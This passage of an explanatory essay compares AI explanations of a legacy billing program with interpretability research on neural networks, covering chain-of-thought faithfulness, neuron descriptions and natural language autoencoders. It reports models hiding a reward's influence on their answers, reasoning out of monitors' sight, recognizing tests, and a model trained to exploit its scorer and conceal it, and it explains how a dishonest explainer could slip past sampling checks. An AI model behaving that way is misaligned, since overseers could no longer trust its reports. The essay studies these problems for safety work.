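| Accounts in region K are exempt | Read the code and run overdue accounts in region K | The fee is always zero | Accept |
| State law is the reason | Search change requests and contracts, and ask the lawyers | No record of the reason, and no answer yet from the lawyers | Label it a guess, and keep the exemption for now |
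| No maximum mentioned | Search a year of bills for balances above 66,666.66 | None | Describe the overflow, and correct it in the new program |

The head of billing would sign for the two open questions, about customers in credit and region K, and set a date for answering them. The decision to correct the overflow is based on one year of bills, so the team should also ask whether any clerk or program depends on the old result. If a programmer enlarges the old program's fee field before the rewrite is finished, the second and last rows will need new tests, even though the line that calculates the fee hasn't changed.

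## AI accounts of neural networks and of a model's own reasoning

AI developers also want explanations of the models themselves, partly to find out whether a model is safe to use. A language model is a neural network, a very long calculation with billions of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers, and nobody decides what each one should do. The explanation can come from the model, which often writes down how it reached an answer, or from a second model that describes what happens inside the first. The main question is often whether the model reported its own reasoning correctly, which didn't matter for documentation of a billing program.

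### Planted hints

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. To test whether this text is faithful, researchers can ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint such as "I think the answer is C". If the model's answer changes from A to C, the hint probably caused the change, since the question is otherwise the same. The researchers then check whether the second chain of thought mentions the hint. If it contains only arguments for C, it leaves out what probably decided the answer.

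The rate at which models admit using hints needs to be corrected for chance, because models sometimes change their answers without a hint. Suppose a model switches to the hinted answer on 120 of 1,000 questions and mentions the hint in 45 of those cases, or 37.5%. If it also switches to the hinted answer on 20 of the questions when researchers ask twice without giving the hint, the hint caused only about 100 of the switches, and the rate is closer to 45%.

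Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a similar case at Anthropic. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, and it always gave one. When they added a line of code that rewarded even numbers, it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Small changes to the prompt altered the effect, and it did not seem to appear through Anthropic's public interface.

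Planting a hint tests an explanation because the researchers know what a complete one would have to mention, but it can't reveal an influence that nobody thought to plant. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) therefore used ordinary questions and looked for contradictions. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the rivers are swapped, with a different argument each time. In that case, the answer probably came first and the arguments were made to fit it. Models trained to reason at length did better in this study, but they weren't entirely faithful either.

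Researchers can also alter the chain of thought. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments that cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it. If a model gives the same answer without the second half of its reasoning, that half wasn't necessary for reaching the answer. *Lie to Me* also reports that three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful in an earlier hint experiment than comparable models without reasoning training. But that experiment used only one type of hint, an appeal to the user's opinion.

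More recent findings are less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. Lindsey adds that, according to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, a chain of thought may become less useful even if it contains no false statements.

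### Predicting activations from a description

If a model's own account is incomplete, researchers can look inside the network. A neuron is a small unit of the network, and its activation is a number showing how strongly it responds to a word. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe neurons in the much older GPT-2 based on their activations on sample texts. They checked each description with a method now called simulation scoring, in which GPT-4 received only the description and a text and predicted the neuron's activation on each word. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, so 1 meant perfect agreement and 0 meant none.

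This resembles using the AI's explanation to predict late fees, then comparing the predictions with the fees the program calculates. The OpenAI team published descriptions of all 307,200 neurons. Over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly.

Even a high score can be misleading. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, imagined a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the description "years 2000 and 2001". The score depended on ten texts, five with the strongest activations and five random ones. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random ones does is

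1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%

The false description would therefore get a perfect score about 99.5% of the time. A tester who picks random balances for the late-fee routine will miss the overflow for the same reason.

The research group EleutherAI illustrates the same bias with a neuron-like feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but simulation scoring penalizes it only lightly because the description covers every case that activates the feature.

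### False alarms, omissions and causes

Huang and colleagues tested the descriptions more strictly. They took 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons that had scored at least 0.8 and treated each description as a claim that the neuron is active on everything the description covers and on nothing else. To find false alarms, they had a model list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and use each in a sentence. To find omissions, they searched a large collection of text for passages that activated the neuron and checked whether the description covered them.

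The neurons were active on 64% of the examples that their descriptions predicted, and the descriptions covered only half of the passages that activated the neurons. One neuron, described as responding to four-digit years, was active on 1959 in one sentence but not on 2003 in another. Among these high-scoring neurons, the original score had a correlation of −0.1 with the stricter measure, so it was useless for judging which descriptions were better.

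Some descriptions were too vague to test properly. One read "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which doesn't make clear whether the neuron should be active on a question mark. More than 30% of all descriptions contained the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues suggested that a programming language might work better than English for writing the descriptions.

They also tested whether the neurons had the effects that their descriptions implied. For example, a model that reads "The year after 2023 is" should continue with 2024. If one neuron carries the year, replacing its activation with the value it had for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The researchers did this with groups of neurons on several tasks, such as changing the tense of a verb or naming a capital city. On most tasks, the neurons they chose using GPT-4's descriptions had about as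 much effect as random ones. Neurons they chose by directly measuring activity on the relevant words had far more effect.

The distinction matters in software too. If the billing program copied the customer's region into a field that no program read, "this field holds the region" would be true, but changing the field would not change any fee. Not all of the poor results are evidence against GPT-4's descriptions. Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the model's behavior in the expected way, so even a perfectly accurate description of one neuron might have failed the test.

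### Functions with known definitions

Nobody has a correct list of what GPT-2's neurons do. In *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by writing more than 2,000 functions themselves and hiding the definitions from the models that had to describe them. Some functions did arithmetic, some rearranged text, and others imitated parts of a network, for example by returning high values for words about road transport. A model could choose inputs, see the outputs and revise its description any number of times.

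The best agent, built on GPT-4, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. It often found a function's general rule but missed a local exception. For example, a function might return each country's capital unless the country is in Asia. Region K is a similar exception.

The result depended heavily on how the researchers checked the descriptions, because a loose description is often enough to recognize a function but not to reproduce it. For the functions that rearranged text, GPT-4's descriptions let another model pick the right example out of three 82% of the time. When the researchers instead ran code that GPT-4 had written to reproduce the function, all ten outputs matched only 23% of the time.

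GPT-4 also chose inputs poorly. It tended to start with words such as "apple" and "dog", which reveal nothing about a function that responds only to spiders. Starting it with a few relevant examples raised its success rate from 56% to 89% on functions that recognize a topic. But good inputs didn't always lead to a correct explanation. In one published run, GPT-4 tested every whole number from −50 to 50. The output fell steeply between 5 and 7, but GPT-4 reported that it fell between −6 and 0.

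GPT-4 is old, and current models would surely do better. A more lasting limitation is that people wrote every function in *FIND*, so each one has a short definition, while a part of a real network may not have one.

### Turning internal activity into text

The newest methods describe the activity of a whole layer at once instead of one neuron at a time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoder consists of two models that start as copies of the model under study. The first receives the layer's activations at one word and writes a short text. The second receives only that text and produces an estimate of the activations. The researchers train both models together to make the estimate as close as possible to the original activations.

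This is a round trip like the one for software, with a list of numbers in place of a program. The measure of success is

1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean)

The score is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 if the text doesn't help. After practice on summaries that another model had written, the pair usually started at 0.3 to 0.4 and later reached 0.6 to 0.8. So even by this measure, the texts lose 20% to 40% of the variation in the activations.

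Like round-trip scores for code, reconstruction scores are easier to interpret against a baseline. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) measures a reconstruction's average similarity to the wrong activations, subtracts it from the similarity to the right ones, and rescales the result so that a perfect match scores 1. If a reconstruction has a similarity of 0.9 to the right activations and an average of 0.6 to the wrong ones, the corrected score is (0.9 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.75.

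The texts about a model's activations do contain information that the model doesn't give when asked. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested the small model Qwen3-8B on essays and books with known authors and dates. Qwen had to identify a writer's native language or age group, or the period of a book, with 32 wordings of the request. For almost every wording, it was more accurate when it read four to eight texts about its own activations than when it read the original passage.

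*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested the common objection that the first model just guesses the nearby words and rewrites them, without drawing on anything else in the activations. It used three copies of a model, each trained to conceal a different secret word. All three received the same input, but the method gave three different answers. A tool that only rewrote the input would have given the same answer each time. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recovered the secret word from most such models by describing how their activations differed from those of the original model. Its method was less successful than the best existing methods at detecting models that training had made broadly harmful.

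### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the texts make false claims about the input at a substantial rate, and that more training did not reduce it. For a couplet about a rabbit, one text included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the input. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several neighboring words were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

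Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this problem is inherent in the method. Reconstruction rewards a text only for containing enough information to identify the right activations, and a text can do that even if it describes them wrongly.

Two models that happen to misread a phrase the same way can pass a round trip for software too. Training them together adds to the risk because it rewards them for sharing a private meaning, such as using "30 or more days" to mean `> 30`.

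Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, which is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording. It is weaker evidence against a false statement that serves as a label, because a paraphrase keeps the error, as when "30 or more" becomes "at least 30 days".

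A better test is to change what the text claims and see whether the model's behavior changes to match. In the couplet, the text suggested that Claude was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the text, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the model ended its line with "mouse" or "house", as the edit predicted. In the experiment that rewarded even numbers, odd answers were more common after changing "reward" to "penalty" in the text than after a random change of the same kind. These tests support the claims about rhymes and rewards much better than a reconstruction score could.

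The claims that matter most for safety are harder to confirm. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the texts contained signs that Claude had recognized a test on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations. Nobody can check directly whether Claude had recognized the test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made test questions more realistic. The signs became less common or stayed the same, as they should if the texts track something real. They warn against taking 26% as the true rate.

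Lindsey reported in December 2026 that tools of this kind are becoming part of the monitors Anthropic uses to watch its models in operation, but can't yet be trusted as a primary line of defense. That fits the evidence. A monitor can usefully send suspicious cases to a person, who then looks for other evidence, even if many of its statements are wrong.

### Comparing code with networks

The checks on code and on networks share a basic method. Somebody turns a description into predictions about inputs that the describer hasn't seen, then runs the system to see what happens. Differences between the systems affect how far this can go:

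| | Old billing program | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Manuals define what each statement does | The arithmetic is exact, but no manual defines what an activation stands for |
| Parts | Named fields and conditions that a person can read | Neurons that may respond to unrelated things, and concepts spread over many neurons |
| Running it | May require a mainframe, a database and other programs | Anyone with a copy of the network can run it on any text |
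| Changing one step | Possible, but takes some preparation | Cheap, because software can overwrite any activation during a run |
| Earlier version | Often still available | Often available, as the model before its latest training |

Software has a large advantage in the first two rows. A parser can list every condition in a COBOL program, but no tool can do the same for a large network. Anthropic's interpretability team long hoped to break networks down into understandable components and describe how they work together. Lindsey writes that the team's priorities have moved toward work that can help with safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar retreat from full reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

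Tools that give only a partial explanation can still be used to check an AI's account. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe one that uses a single fixed calculation at each layer to show which concepts are present. It produces words rather than sentences, but such a simple calculation has less scope than a language model to add things that aren't there.

Causal explanations are easier to test in neural networks than in legacy code. The late-fee code can't show why region K is exempt, but "the model chose an even number because of the reward" is a claim about something that happens while the model runs. An experimenter can therefore change the activations that seem to represent the reward and see whether the answer changes. Explaining why training produced a model that behaves this way may require records, as explaining region K's exemption does.

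### An explainer with a reason to mislead

So far, the explainer's mistakes have been honest ones. Suppose instead that somebody has added a line to the billing program that cancels the late fee on one particular account, and that the explainer is deliberately hiding it. Every sentence in its explanation is true. It just doesn't mention the line. Here is how some of the checks would do:

| Check | Would it reveal the hidden exemption? |
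|---|---|
| The explainer's own confidence scores and source labels | No |
| Tests based on the explanation | Only if a test happens to use that account |
| Rebuilding the program from the explanation | Only if the comparison includes that account |
| Comparing the old program with a translation by the same model | No, if the model copied the line |
| Searching real bills for overdue accounts without a fee | Yes, if the account was overdue in that period |
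| Listing every condition with a parser | Yes |

The last two work because they rely on the program or its records, not on the explainer. Citations help somewhat because a reviewer can look up the lines, but the explainer chooses which lines to cite. A second model that reads the code might notice and report the exemption, unless it has the same reason to hide it.

Random sampling is also weaker against a dishonest explainer, which may need only one false claim to mislead. If 1% of claims are false by accident, 299 random checks will almost certainly find at least one. If only one claim in 1,000 is false, 299 checks have just a 30% chance of including it, even with perfect reviewers. The team should also choose its sample after the explanation is finished and keep it secret, because an explainer with access to the sample could make only those claims true.

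No parser's list is available for a neural network, and the model may behave differently if it recognizes a test. Asking the model directly doesn't solve this, because it may not answer honestly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that their method may avoid this problem, because training rewards the describing model for encoding the activations, regardless of what the original model would have revealed. But they concede that the describing model, which starts as a copy of the original, may be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behavior.

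The best available test is to hide something in a model deliberately and check whether an auditor finds it. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. The model developed dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. An AI auditor then had to find the motive behind them. With the activation texts but no access to the training data, it succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% without the texts.

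That is a real improvement, though the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time. If runs were independent and each succeeded 13% of the time, ten runs would have a 75% chance of at least one success. But they would also produce many wrong theories, and an investigator who didn't already know the secret would need another way to tell which was right. A motive that researchers train into a model may also be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

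### From trust in code explanations to trust in AI

Someone impressed by AI explanations of COBOL might make an argument like this:

1. AI explanations of old code are mostly true.
2. A model that can explain code can explain a neural network about as well.
3. The model has no reason to mislead anyone.
4. The errors that remain do little harm.
5. So people can rely on AI accounts of AI systems.

The evidence for the first step is decent, but much of it, such as Nikita and Thiyagarajan's COBOL benchmark, could only be gathered by running the programs. It supports trust in explanations that people can check, but the argument depends on more than that.

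Explaining a network is harder than explaining code, and there is less to check the result against. Tests by Huang and colleagues and by Schwettmann and colleagues show that a description can pass an easy test and fail a stricter one. The argument against the second step is that networks lack readable parts, which would still be a problem for a better explainer. It doesn't depend on the failure rates in these tests, which used models that are now out of date. OpenAI found that stronger models wrote better descriptions of neurons, and this trend may continue, but researchers will need good tests to know whether it has.

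The third step is plausible for a billing program, because the explainer has no stake in how the program calculates late fees. It is much less safe when a model or a close copy of it describes the model, and a company uses that description to help decide whether to release or retrain it. If training rewards explanations that reassure people, a model can learn to write reassuring ones even if it has no bad intentions.

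The consequences of error also differ. A company can refund a wrong late fee once a customer complains, but it could release a dangerous AI model if it relies on an account that gets 99 things right and omits the model's tendency to hide its actions.

These accounts can also be used more modestly, as leads to check against other evidence, which requires none of the four premises. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The texts about its activations kept mentioning Russian long before the answer began, as if the user were a Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues followed this up by searching the training data, where they found questions that somebody had translated into English without translating the answers. Because they found the fault in the data itself, the finding doesn't depend on whether the texts were accurate.
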